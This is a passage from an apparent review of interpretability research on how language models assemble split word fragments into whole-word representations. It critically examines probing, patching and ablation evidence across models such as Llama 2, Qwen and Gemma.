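Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) later used the same technique in *Defragmenting Language Models* to look for parts of words as well as whole words, in 14 languages and mainly in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that the beginning of a word often becomes readable before the full word does. When "Layla" is split into L·ay·la, for example, "Lay" is readable at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" is readable at "la" in the fifth. They conclude that the inner lexicon also contains parts of words, which serve as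 steps toward the whole word. But "Lay" would also be readable at "ay" if the hidden state simply recorded the tokens so far.

### Token information fades as the word forms

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. From the hidden state at one position, each probe predicted the token at that position, at one of the three positions before it, or at the next position. The tokens of a word or name became harder to read from the hidden state at the position where it was complete. If that hidden state held a list of the tokens, a probe should be able to read each of them.

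At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens after the early layers, but at the last token of a split word their accuracy dropped sharply within those layers. The same happened with multi-token names such as "Star Wars", where information about "Star" faded from the hidden state at "Wars". The effect was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. When a name was a single token, the probes could still identify the token before it nearly 100% of the time, so the loss occurs mainly where several tokens have just formed a unit.

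The probes might also have failed because few of these words and names appeared in their training text. Feucht and colleagues found that the names and other sequences in the test occurred in that text at similar rates. The effect remained after they removed the few common sequences.

This makes it less likely that the model repeats a word from a plain list of its tokens. Erasure is a strong term for the result, which shows only that linear probes can no longer read the tokens, and they may still be present in another form. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 wrote out the original tokens from hidden states in layers 5 to 7. Either the hidden state still encoded the tokens, or it identified the word and the rest of the network supplied the spelling.

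Feucht and colleagues then tried to use the effect to list a model's implicit vocabulary, their term for what Kaplan and colleagues call the inner lexicon. They defined an erasure score for any sequence of n tokens that runs from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

For each position t in the sequence, the sum covers the two preceding tokens, i = −1 and i = −2. δ(t, i) is the probability the layer 1 probe gives the correct token at position t + i, minus the probability the layer 9 probe gives it, so it is large when token information disappears between those layers. The sign s is +1 if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. If the hidden state at the end of Cal·g·ary loses "Cal" and "g", the score for "Calgary" rises, but the score for g·ary falls because "Cal" lies outside that sequence.

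A program used these scores to cut 500 Wikipedia articles into segments, and the researchers kept the multi-token segments that occurred more than once. Split words or names made up 44.9% of the 1,808 segments from Llama 2, but only 5% of the 892 from Llama 3. Llama 2's high-scoring segments included "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", but also the fragment "Eurocop", and Llama 3's list included "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's implicit vocabulary consists of longer expressions because its token vocabulary is four times as large and includes more words as single tokens. There is no independent list of what the model treats as a unit, so nobody can say which odd items are errors.

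With Llama 2, the method also found only about 1.6% of the split words in those articles. The probe results are averages over about 80,000 last tokens, so the fading is common even though the score is poor at detecting words. The method could miss a word that showed the effect because the word occurred only once or because an overlapping sequence scored higher.

Feucht and colleagues also give a reason to expect that a model stores whole words. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n·ort·he·astern, and none of those pieces suggests "north" or "east". The meaning of "patrolling" doesn't follow from "pat" and "rolling" either. A model has to learn such combinations individually and keep them somewhere in its parameters. The argument is weaker for eat·ing, whose meaning a model could work out from its parts. Neither the argument nor the probes show that the fading helps to form the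 word. It could equally be a side effect, and Feucht and colleagues did not intervene in the process to test this.

### How the network might find the word

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first brings information from the earlier tokens to the last one, and that the MLPs then use it to retrieve the whole word from the inner lexicon. They describe this lexicon as "soft", meaning that a word emerges from a combination of several vectors rather than from a single entry, and that more than one layer may store it.

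For the attention step, they measured how much weight the second token gave to the first in 5,571 two-token words, each in its original context. For comparison, they measured how much weight single-token words gave to the token before them, which belongs to a different word. In layers 1 and 2, the weight was much higher within split words than in the comparison. From layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower, possibly because the model had already collected the necessary information from the first token. Words of three and four tokens gave similar results. Attention weights show where information could have come from, but not what it was or whether the model used it.

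To study retrieval, the researchers returned to the words with typos and applied the logit lens to the output of each MLP, before the network adds it to the residual stream. If the MLPs supply the word, it should appear in their output before it appears in the hidden state, and it did, by a few layers. The correct word was readable in the output of at least one MLP for 70% of the words, compared with 66% in the hidden states. This order is consistent with retrieval, but an MLP that calculated the word's vector from the pieces, without looking anything up, would produce the same order. Busigin and Pinter later challenged the retrieval step with a finer analysis of the first layers.

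### Removing the updates that match the word

Kaplan and colleagues also used ablation to test whether the MLPs' contributions matter. They split words with common endings, such as eat·ing and connect·ion, and used the logit lens to find the MLP outputs at the ending that matched the whole word. When they set these outputs to zero, in only about 5% of layers (one or two of the 32), the share of words that the lens could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little or no effect.

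The result is less surprising than the numbers suggest. Because the hidden state h is a running sum, its lens score for a word with embedding w is also a sum, leaving aside rescaling:

w · h = w · e + Σ (w · a) + Σ (w · m)

Here e is the token's embedding, and a and m are the outputs of attention and the MLPs in each layer. The researchers removed the m terms that pointed most clearly towards the word, then measured how far h still pointed towards it. This score was almost certain to fall unless other layers made up for the loss, and the experiment does show that they mostly didn't. But it can't show that the model depends on the word for anything, because the researchers used the same lens to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them.

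Another experiment avoids this circularity by measuring the model's answer. The model had to complete the sentence "The capital of [country] is", where the country's name is normally a single token but was split into two.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Name split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Name split, outputs matching the country's name removed | 41% |

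Splitting the names lowered the score by only 7 points. Removing random outputs lowered it by another 14, so part of the drop comes from disturbing the network, whichever outputs are removed. Removing the outputs that matched the name instead lowered it by 47, which is 33 more than the random removal. This difference is Kaplan and colleagues' best evidence that the model uses what the MLPs write at the last token of a split word.

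It is still uncertain what the model lost, because setting an MLP's output to zero removes everything the MLP contributed at that position, not just the part that resembles the country's name. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that facts about a subject collect at its last token. An output that matches "France" may well also carry facts about France, possibly including its capital. In that case, accuracy would fall even if the model could still put the name together.

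Making the same deletions with single-token names would help show what the deletions remove. If accuracy fell just as far, the missing information would probably be facts about the country, not the assembled name. Kaplan and colleagues give a score for single-token names, but only without deletions. They could also have removed only the name's direction from the MLP's output. Random removal is a rather weak control because it can affect any layer, whereas the matching outputs may be concentrated in the layers that matter most for recalling facts.

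With 41% remaining, the model still named many capitals correctly without the outputs that the lens had picked out, so some information about the country must have reached the answer by another route, such as attention, other MLP outputs or the name's first token.

### One vector in place of several tokens

If a single hidden state represents a word, the model should be able to use that state in place of the word's fragments. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding new words to Llama 2's vocabulary. For each word that Patchscopes could recover, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer where recovery succeeded. They converted this state into an input embedding and an output embedding, using a mapping fitted only on existing tokens. They then briefly trained the new embeddings on 20 million tokens, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

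On English Wikipedia, the original model predicted the next token correctly 52.2% of the time. The model with the larger vocabulary scored 51.9% when its new embeddings came from hidden states and 47.3% when they were averages of the fragments' embeddings. The gap between the two methods was much larger on Arabic Wikipedia, where the original model scored 53.5%, hidden-state embeddings gave 53.2%, and averages gave 21.1%. The hidden state therefore contains information that the average lacks, and the model can use it in ordinary prediction as well as in a repetition exercise.

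This supports the claim that one vector can stand for a whole word. It doesn't show that the model relies on that vector when it reads the fragments normally, because the separate tokens are then still available to later positions. The researchers also added only words that had passed the Patchscopes test, which made a positive result more likely.

### From fragments to single letters

Almost all of this evidence comes from pieces of several letters. An eleven-letter word such as "development", cut into at most five pieces, keeps at least one piece of three letters or more, which can rule out most other words. In t·a·b·l·e, each token occurs in thousands of words, and only all five in order identify "table". The random splits may have cut some four- and five-letter words entirely into single letters, but Kaplan and colleagues don't report recovery by number of pieces. Their attention measurements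 stop at four tokens.

Their main splitting experiment also kept the preceding text in normal tokens and split only the word under study. In the letter-token benchmarks, the whole question arrives as single letters, so the model has to assemble many words at once with no intact words nearby to help. A model could therefore join dev·elop·ment reliably and still fail to form "development" from eleven separate letters.

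## Which parts of the network join the fragments

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that attention gathers a word's fragments at its last token and that the MLPs then retrieve the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter tested both steps with activation patching, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They found that most of the joining happens around the second of the model's 32 layers. They also argue that the MLPs compute the word's representation gradually rather than retrieving it as a stored entry.

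### A score for how well a word comes together

Busigin and Pinter define canonicity as the cosine similarity between the hidden states of a split word and its single-token form at the last token. They measure it in the next-to-last layer because it best predicts the model's behaviour there. In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, canonicity averages 0.97 and the model's top prediction usually matches the one for the intact word. In the lowest fifth, it averages 0.65 and the predictions usually differ.

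The same word can score very differently depending on where the cut falls. Besides ad·vanced and advance·d, the researchers give several more cases:

| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Bad split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh·own | 0.96 | show·n | 0.29 |
| median | med·ian | 0.92 | media·n | 0.26 |
| gender | g·ender | 0.98 | ge·nder | 0.36 |
| cried | c·ried | 0.92 | cr·ied | 0.29 |

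After show·n, the model's most likely continuation is "ights", which would turn the "n" into "nights". Splitting a word at a grammatical boundary doesn't guarantee a good result, since show·n and advance·d both separate a verb from its ending. These are extreme examples, chosen for the large difference between the two splits.

A model could get a low score even if it had identified the word, because it might represent the word in a form other than the usual one. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge this, and their results apply only to the process that leads to the usual form.

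### Pairs of words that share a fragment

To find out which components matter, the researchers paired splits whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30. Some pairs share the last fragment, as in po·or and err·or. The model starts from the same embedding at "or" in both runs, so any difference that develops there must come from the first fragment, through attention. Other pairs share the first fragment, as in fo·lder and fo·od. Attention then draws on the same "fo" in both runs, and the difference between the runs starts with the last fragment.

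For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one and measured what share of the gap this closed. They number the layers from 0, so Layer 1 is the second.

| Shared fragment | Output copied | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Last (po·or, err·or) | Layer 1 attention | 53% |
| First (fo·lder, fo·od) | Layer 1 attention | 1% |
| First (fo·lder, fo·od) | Layer 1 MLP | 53% |

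Attention may still be important in words like "folder", despite the 1%. Patching can detect a component only if its output differs between the two runs. When two words share their first fragment, their Layer 1 attention outputs are almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.948, so exchanging them changes very little.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) shows this problem in another task, in which a model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Different attention heads seemed specific to the task depending on whether the comparison sentence had a year ending in 01 or 00. Busigin and Pinter reduce the problem by using two kinds of pair, each of which reveals a step that the other hides.

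The patches also changed what the model predicted. Patching in the Layer 1 attention output from the successful run raised the share of top predictions that matched those for the intact word from 3.5% to 27.6%, compared with 60.4% in the successful run. The MLP patch raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%, compared with 64.0%. Outputs copied from unrelated words closed only 1% and 2% of these gaps.

Attention in early layers also draws on neighbouring words in ordinary text, so the researchers repeated the attention experiment with pairs of whole words such as "the cat" and "a cat". For this test they measured similarity to the other run's hidden state, because a two-word phrase has no single-token form. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for the phrases and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 attention therefore affects the representation of a split word far more than that of a two-word phrase.

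The MLP result is more open to doubt. Busigin and Pinter take it to mean that the MLP combines the last fragment with the information attention brought. But the last fragments differ in these pairs, so the copied output also includes whatever the MLP computes from the last fragment alone. Copying the MLP output from a third word with the same ending but a different beginning would separate the two effects. If that output closed much less of the gap, the original result would depend on the combination.

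Removing the MLP's output gives more direct evidence that the model depends on it. Zeroing the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last fragment lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the Layer 0 MLP's output had a similar effect. Removing any single MLP output after Layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93.

### What attention brings to the last fragment

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, every position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much weight the head gives to the second position's value when it brings information to the first.

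In the pairs with the same last fragment, the output of head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap. Heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%, more than the sum of the separate effects. Nearly all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first fragment, and exchanging queries, keys or attention weights made almost no difference. The bad result for err·or therefore has to do with the information the heads move from "err", not with too little attention to it.

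The vectors that the three heads add point only slightly towards the intact word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. How closely the heads' combined output aligns with the embedding correlates moderately with success (0.52). Busigin and Pinter describe this output as a nudge, dependent on the first fragment, that the MLP then uses to form the word.

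*Information Flow Routes* provides evidence for the attention step without artificially splitting words. It estimates how much each component contributes to a hidden state during a single run. Using 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B, it identified heads in the lower layers that bring information from a word's earlier fragments to its later ones. These heads were among the most important in their layers at those later fragments but mattered little elsewhere.

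### Fragments that belong together in GPT-2's weights

Researchers can also examine an attention head's parameters to see which fragments it tends to connect, without running any text through the model. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues did this for the first layer of GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*.

In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. The score that sets the attention from position i to position j can therefore be expanded into separate terms. One of them depends on the two tokens and hardly at all on where they stand:

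T(i, j) = (eᵢ · W · eⱼ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here W combines the head's query and key parameters, and σ is a rescaling factor for each position. The researchers chose a second fragment, such as "iens", and calculated T for all 50,257 tokens that could precede it. In head 7, the tokens with the highest T for "iens" were "␣sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "yo", the highest was "Tok".

To test this beyond selected examples, they checked whether tokens that often precede a given token in web text also get high scores. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Head 7 averaged 0.88, and the other eleven heads ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. Head 7 also links "Korea" to "North" and "chloride" to "sodium", so it seems to give high scores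 to tokens that commonly occur together, whether or not they form a single word.

The terms that depend on position add a preference for nearby tokens. Together, the two preferences would direct attention from "iens" to a "sap" just before it rather than one in an earlier sentence. But a preference for nearby tokens is of little use when a word is already complete, and Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model turns it off. Their analysis shows where attention is likely to go, but not what information the head moves or what later layers do with it.

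### Words in three to six fragments

Busigin and Pinter next split words into as many as six fragments. They used pairs that differ only in the first fragment, such as ant·ic·ipa·tion and part·ic·ipa·tion, so that the distinguishing information had the furthest to travel to reach the last one. This time they copied the whole hidden state at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. This was Layer 2 for two fragments, Layer 5 for three, and Layer 6 for six. The third fragment adds about three layers, but each further fragment adds less than one.

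Distance within the word matters as well as the number of fragments. When three-fragment words differed only in the middle, the patch reached 80% at Layer 3, compared with Layer 5 when they differed at the start.

By these layers, the last position has enough information for the rest of the network to produce the right result, but the fragments may not yet be fully combined into a word. If the last position of ant·ic·ipa·tion has received "ant" but not yet combined it with the other fragments, copying its hidden state will still transfer "ant", and later layers can finish combining them. The evidence that the MLPs do most of their combining by Layer 3 comes from two-fragment words, so in longer words the process could continue somewhat beyond these layers.

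The fragments in between help pass information about the first fragment to the last position. Both words in the pair have "ic" and "ipa" in the same places, so any difference between the runs at those positions must have come from the first fragment. The researchers copied the hidden states at those positions from the failed run into the successful one, which replaced the correct information about the first fragment with the wrong information. If the last position relies on these hidden states, canonicity should fall.

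In five-fragment words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window came about one layer later for each position further into the word. Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. These drops are larger than they may seem, because even failed splits have a canonicity well above zero. In five-fragment words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the positions can partly make up for one another.

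Most of the canonicity nevertheless remained, probably because the last position can also get information directly from the first. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), which named the detokenization hypothesis, describes an attention head that does this. In four-token words, head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attends more from the last token to the first than to the tokens in between. If information can travel both directly and by several indirect routes, that would help explain why extra fragments require so few extra layers.

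### Models that encode position differently

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which came from eight families and had between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. In each model, the MLP contribution peaked during or just after the layers in which the last position drew on the first. But the number of layers varied widely with how the models encode token order.

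GPT-2 and some other older models learn a separate vector for each position number and add it to the token's embedding. Llama and many other current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so how well they match depends on the distance between tokens. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance. The table shows the first layer at which copying the last hidden state closed at least 80% of the gap.

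| Position method | Models | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-J 6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share a tokenizer and a training corpus, the Pile. For two fragments, GPT-J, which uses RoPE, reached 80% at Layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned position embeddings, reached it at Layer 5. Size is unlikely to explain the difference. Although GPT-J is over four times as large as GPT-Neo, the much smaller Pythia-410M, which also uses RoPE, reached 80% by Layer 3. The evidence is still a correlation across twelve models that differ in many ways. Training two otherwise identical models with different position methods would be a much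 stronger test.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head can pick out the preceding token in one step, while a model with learned positions must first compute how far apart two tokens are. They have not tested this, and Kamoda and colleagues' results complicate it. In the smallest GPT-2, which also learns its positions, first-layer attention already favours nearby tokens, and head 7 also favours the right fragments. Yet in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the last hidden state at Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. If these larger models have similar first-layer heads, something other than a failure to find nearby tokens must cause the delay. A general preference for nearby tokens may be too imprecise to retrieve one particular fragment cleanly.

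### Does the MLP look the word up?

To test the retrieval account, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last fragment by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal strength, and then declined. Because they saw no jump or plateau, they conclude that the MLP does not retrieve a discrete stored entry.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it scales the output only after the MLP has computed it. Suppose the MLP did retrieve exactly one stored vector v and added it to the hidden state h. The similarity between the scaled result and the intact word w would be

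cos(h + αv, w) = (h + αv) · w / (|h + αv| |w|)

The cosine similarity between h + αv and w changes smoothly with α wherever v came from. If h = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and w = (1, 1), it is 0.71 at α = 0, 1 at α = 1 and 0.86 at α = 4, so even a perfect lookup would produce a rise followed by a fall. The experiment measured similarity almost 30 layers later, and the layers in between could have turned a gradual change into a sudden one. The smooth curve is therefore some evidence that later layers don't treat recognition of a word as all-or-nothing, but it is little evidence about how the MLP arrived at its output.

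A lookup can also be gradual in itself. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described an MLP as a store of paired keys and values:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The MLP compares the incoming hidden state x with each key kᵢ. The function f turns each match into a coefficient, and the output is the sum of all the values vᵢ weighted by their coefficients. In a study of a 16-layer model, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token in the layer's output differed from the top-ranked token of every individual value.

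A lexicon stored in this way would have no single entry for "poor". Many neurons would each contribute a little, and most would also respond to other words, much like the shared neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases. Kaplan and colleagues mean this kind of store when they call the lexicon "soft". So even if the scaling experiment did rule out retrieving one entry at a time, it would not rule out the lexicon they propose.

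The formula alone doesn't settle the matter in favour of lookup either, because it describes what any MLP of this type computes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents retrieval as one interpretation of it. The more useful distinction is whether the MLP has parameters devoted to particular combinations of fragments. Consider a neuron with the activation

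max(0, a + b − 1)

where a is the strength of the signal for "po" and b the strength of the signal for "or", each between 0 and 1. With only one of the signals present, the neuron stays at 0. With both at full strength, it reaches 1. It has in effect memorised that these two fragments belong together, but when "or" is present its activation rises gradually with the signal for "po".

Changing the MLP's input would test this better than scaling its output. Researchers could gradually replace the attention signal for "err" with the one for "po" and record which neurons become active. They could then remove the neurons that respond most to po·or. If this impaired the model's processing of "poor" but not of other words ending in "or", the MLP would have something close to an entry for "poor". If it impaired the processing of all these words equally, a more general way of combining fragments would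 be the better explanation.

Timing is a more serious problem for Kaplan and colleagues' account. They see the MLPs begin to supply the word around layers 3 and 4, but by then removing any one MLP output hardly affects canonicity. Several later MLPs might supply the same word, so losing one makes little difference. Or their outputs might matter for something that canonicity doesn't measure, such as recalling a country's capital. Any lookup that canonicity depends on probably happens in the first few layers, before the updates Kaplan and colleagues identified.

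### Predicting failure from the early layers

If the early layers largely determine the outcome, it should be predictable from their hidden states. Busigin and Pinter averaged the hidden states at the last fragment for two groups of splits, the fifth with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. Their probe is the direction from one average to the other. They classify a new split by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

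At Layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe built from isolated words reached 0.91 on other words in sentences. When the researchers shuffled the labels, performance fell to chance. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

The probe would do worse on all splits than these figures suggest, because the researchers left out the middle 60%, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The probe may also rely partly on the last fragment itself, since an "n" or a "d" on its own could predict failure whatever comes before it. The researchers didn't let splits of the same word appear in both training and testing, but the same ending could still appear in both. Testing only on endings that were absent from training would show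 how much the probe depends on the ending.

Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to detect badly split words before the model writes its answer. The obvious use is for rare words, technical terms and names, which tokenizers usually split. Patchscopes could test whether the probe is right about such words, which canonicity can't do. If the probe works, the model should be able to repeat the words the probe rates highly and fail to repeat those it rates poorly.

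## Whether answering letter-by-letter questions depends on rebuilt words

Busigin and Pinter traced how attention and the MLPs join two to six fragments into a word. They didn't test whether a model needs the joined word to answer a question, or what happens when a whole question arrives as single letters. Yang and colleagues studied both. They conclude that models rebuild words from letter tokens, a process they call word recovery, and that correct answers depend on the rebuilt words.

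The experiments give fairly good evidence that information has to pass between the letters of a word in the early layers. They give weaker evidence that the model then relies on a representation of the whole word, because the experiment that removes this representation doesn't control for the damage that any removal might do.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, tested on four multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and OpenbookQA covers basic science facts and their applications.

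### Counting the words that become readable

The recovery score measures how many of a text's normal tokens appear among the logit lens's five best matches at any position when the text arrives in letter tokens. Let P(ℓ) be the set of all tokens among these matches at layer ℓ. Let T be the set of tokens in the text's canonical tokenization, with repeats removed. The score is

R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

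The sentence "Cats chase small birds" might have the canonical tokens "Cats", "␣chase", "␣small" and "␣birds". Split into letter tokens, it has 22 positions, including the three spaces, so each layer produces up to 110 guesses. If the guesses at layer 4 include only two of the canonical tokens, "␣small" and "␣birds", the score there is 2/4, or 50%. If the guesses at layer 12 also include "␣chase", the score there is 75%. The main results give each model's score at its best layer.

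The example assumes that the spaces between words stay in the input. Yang and colleagues don't say clearly whether they kept the spaces, but a worked example in their appendix shows them as underscores. The spaces therefore seem to have remained as separate tokens, which would have shown the models where each word began.

Because the score pools the guesses from all positions, "␣birds" would count even if it appeared only at the "l" of "small", where the model might simply be predicting the next word. The researchers' stricter version accepts a token only at the positions of its own characters:

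R_group(ℓ) = (1 / |T|) Σ 1[t ∈ P_group(ℓ, t)]

The sum covers every token t in T. P_group(ℓ, t) contains only the guesses made at the positions of t, and the bracket equals 1 if t is among them and 0 otherwise. If "␣birds" had appeared only at the "l" of "small", the layer 4 score in the example would fall from 50% to 25%. In the experiment, the stricter scores were only slightly lower. The ranking of the models stayed the same, and recovery rose at about the same layers, so stray matches elsewhere in the text don't explain the main result.

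The stricter version still counts a guess made before the word is complete. After "Cats chase small bi", a model could easily guess "birds" from the context and the first two letters. To separate guessing from rebuilding, the researchers would need to look only at a word's last letter and include words the context doesn't suggest.

Some tokens also need no rebuilding. A question mark is the same token in both tokenizations, so the lens should find it at its own position from the start. In "What is natural gas?", which has five canonical tokens if each word is one token, the question mark would add 20 percentage points to the score. The effect is smaller in longer questions, but a score of 50% still doesn't necessarily mean the model has rebuilt half of the words.

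The number of guesses per position matters less. When Yang and colleagues varied it from 1 to 20, the scores rose with it, but recovery began and levelled off at much the same layers. They also found recovery when they split the text at random instead of into single letters.

### Scores and layers

The table gives accuracy in percent, first with normal tokens and then with letter tokens. The recovery columns give the score at the best layer, also in percent.

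| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Recovery | Qwen2.5-7B | Recovery | Llama-3.2-3B | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8 → 93.3 | 96.8 | 95.6 → 93.3 | 53.8 | 88.6 → 52.8 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.6 → 86.6 | 96.6 | 91.6 → 87.6 | 55.4 | 76.6 → 42.8 | 71.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7 → 74.8 | 96.4 | 85.3 → 76.2 | 51.1 | 73.9 → 40.5 | 55.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 87.8 → 80.0 | 95.7 | 86.6 → 78.4 | 51.6 | 77.0 → 46.2 | 58.6 |

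In Gemma, most words become readable in the early layers and stay readable through the rest of the network. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early, and its score then rises sharply in the middle and late layers. One version of the paper describes Qwen's recovery as two-stage, like Llama's, while another describes only Llama's that way. Each model's curve looks much the same on all four benchmarks, so the pattern seems to depend on the model rather than the questions.

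Llama's late rise may partly reflect predictions of the next word. Llama-3.2-3B uses one matrix for both its input and output embeddings, so in late layers the lens may detect words the model is about to predict. For example, "␣gas" is a likely next word after "natural", and the pooled score would count it. But Llama still showed two stages under the stricter version, which ignores predictions made before the word begins, so at least part of the late rise must come from the word's own positions.

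### Does recovery explain robustness?

Gemma and Qwen both answer 93.3% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly when the questions are written in letter tokens, although the lens finds 96.8% of the tokens in Gemma and only 53.8% in Qwen. These results don't fit the hypothesis that models cope with letter tokens by rebuilding words, since models that rebuild more words should then lose less accuracy.

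Llama's results fit the idea that accuracy depends on rebuilt words even less well. Llama has a higher recovery score than Qwen on every benchmark, yet it loses 31 to 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen loses 2 to 9. On ARC-Challenge, Llama keeps only about a third of its margin over guessing. In the same paper, Mistral-7B loses 58 points on ARC-Easy, so it got at most 42% right on a test where guessing gives about 25%.

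Llama is the smallest of the three main models, which may explain some of its loss. But size can't explain all of it, since Ghosh and Jyothi also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama lost far more than a Qwen model of the same size.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no single architectural feature readily explains the differences between families. They report that within a family, robustness correlates strongly with recovery in the early layers. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and two of Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion). Any two points lie on a line, so the Gemma comparison can't establish a correlation by itself, and three Qwen models don't add much evidence. Larger models might also be better at both recovery and answering without one causing the other.

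Early recovery accounts for the contrast between Gemma and Llama, because Gemma recovers most words early and Llama only about a quarter. It explains Qwen's performance less well. Qwen answers about as well as Gemma, even though its score never exceeds 55.4% at any layer, early or late.

One possible reason is that the lens misses words in Qwen. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that in several models with separate input and output embeddings, a token's two embeddings are largely orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions. The hidden states in such a model move from the input directions to the output directions across the layers, so a word could be present in a middle layer without closely matching its input embedding. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output embeddings, while Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B each use one set for both. Sharing is common among open models,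 but *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that the larger Llama 3 models also keep the two sets separate.

If the lens works differently in the two kinds of model, their recovery scores can't be compared directly. This also affects comparisons within the Qwen family, because the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions share one set and the 7-billion version doesn't.

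Alternatively, Qwen may rebuild only some words but answer well because they are the important ones. The score gives "the" the same weight as "gas". Or Qwen may work with smaller groups of letters that never form a canonical token. Sorting the questions by whether the lens finds their key words would be a useful check. If Qwen did just as well on questions where the lens didn't find them, either the lens had missed those words or Qwen didn't need them as whole-word units.

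### Removing the word from the hidden states

The comparison between models can't show whether any one model uses the words that the lens finds. Yang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the direction of each word's output embedding w from the hidden states at its letters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

They applied the subtraction at every layer from a starting layer ℓ₀ to the last, recorded the model's accuracy, and repeated this with different starting layers.

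In all three models, accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction began in the early layers where words first become readable. The drop shrank as the starting layer moved later, until the subtraction made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the rest of the network needs the words early on but has already used them by the later layers.

In Llama, the lens finds only about a quarter of the words at the early stage, but subtraction from that point on causes a large drop in accuracy. Later the lens finds most of the words, but removing them then has little effect. Yang and colleagues infer that Llama's answers depend mostly on the few words recovered early and that the later, fuller recovery is largely redundant. This would also explain why Llama can have a higher peak score than Qwen and still answer much worse.

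The choice of starting layers weakens this inference. A subtraction that begins at layer 3 continues through every later layer, so it changes far more layers than one that begins at layer 20. Any harmful change would tend to do more damage if it started earlier. For Llama, an early start also removes the words that become readable later, so the experiment never removes the early quarter alone. Applying the subtraction to only a few layers at a time would show more directly when the words matter.

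The small effect in late layers isn't specific to words either. By then, the position where the model forms its answer probably already holds most of the information the model uses from the question, so removing almost anything from the question's letters might have little effect.

### What a control would have to rule out

An ablation can lower accuracy simply by disturbing the network. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in experiments on BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed the directions that allowed a probe to identify a grammatical property, and compared the result with removing the same number of random directions.

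BERT normally predicted 94.1% of words correctly in the test. Removing the 264 directions related to basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it to 89.7%. Most of the damage therefore came from losing information about parts of speech.

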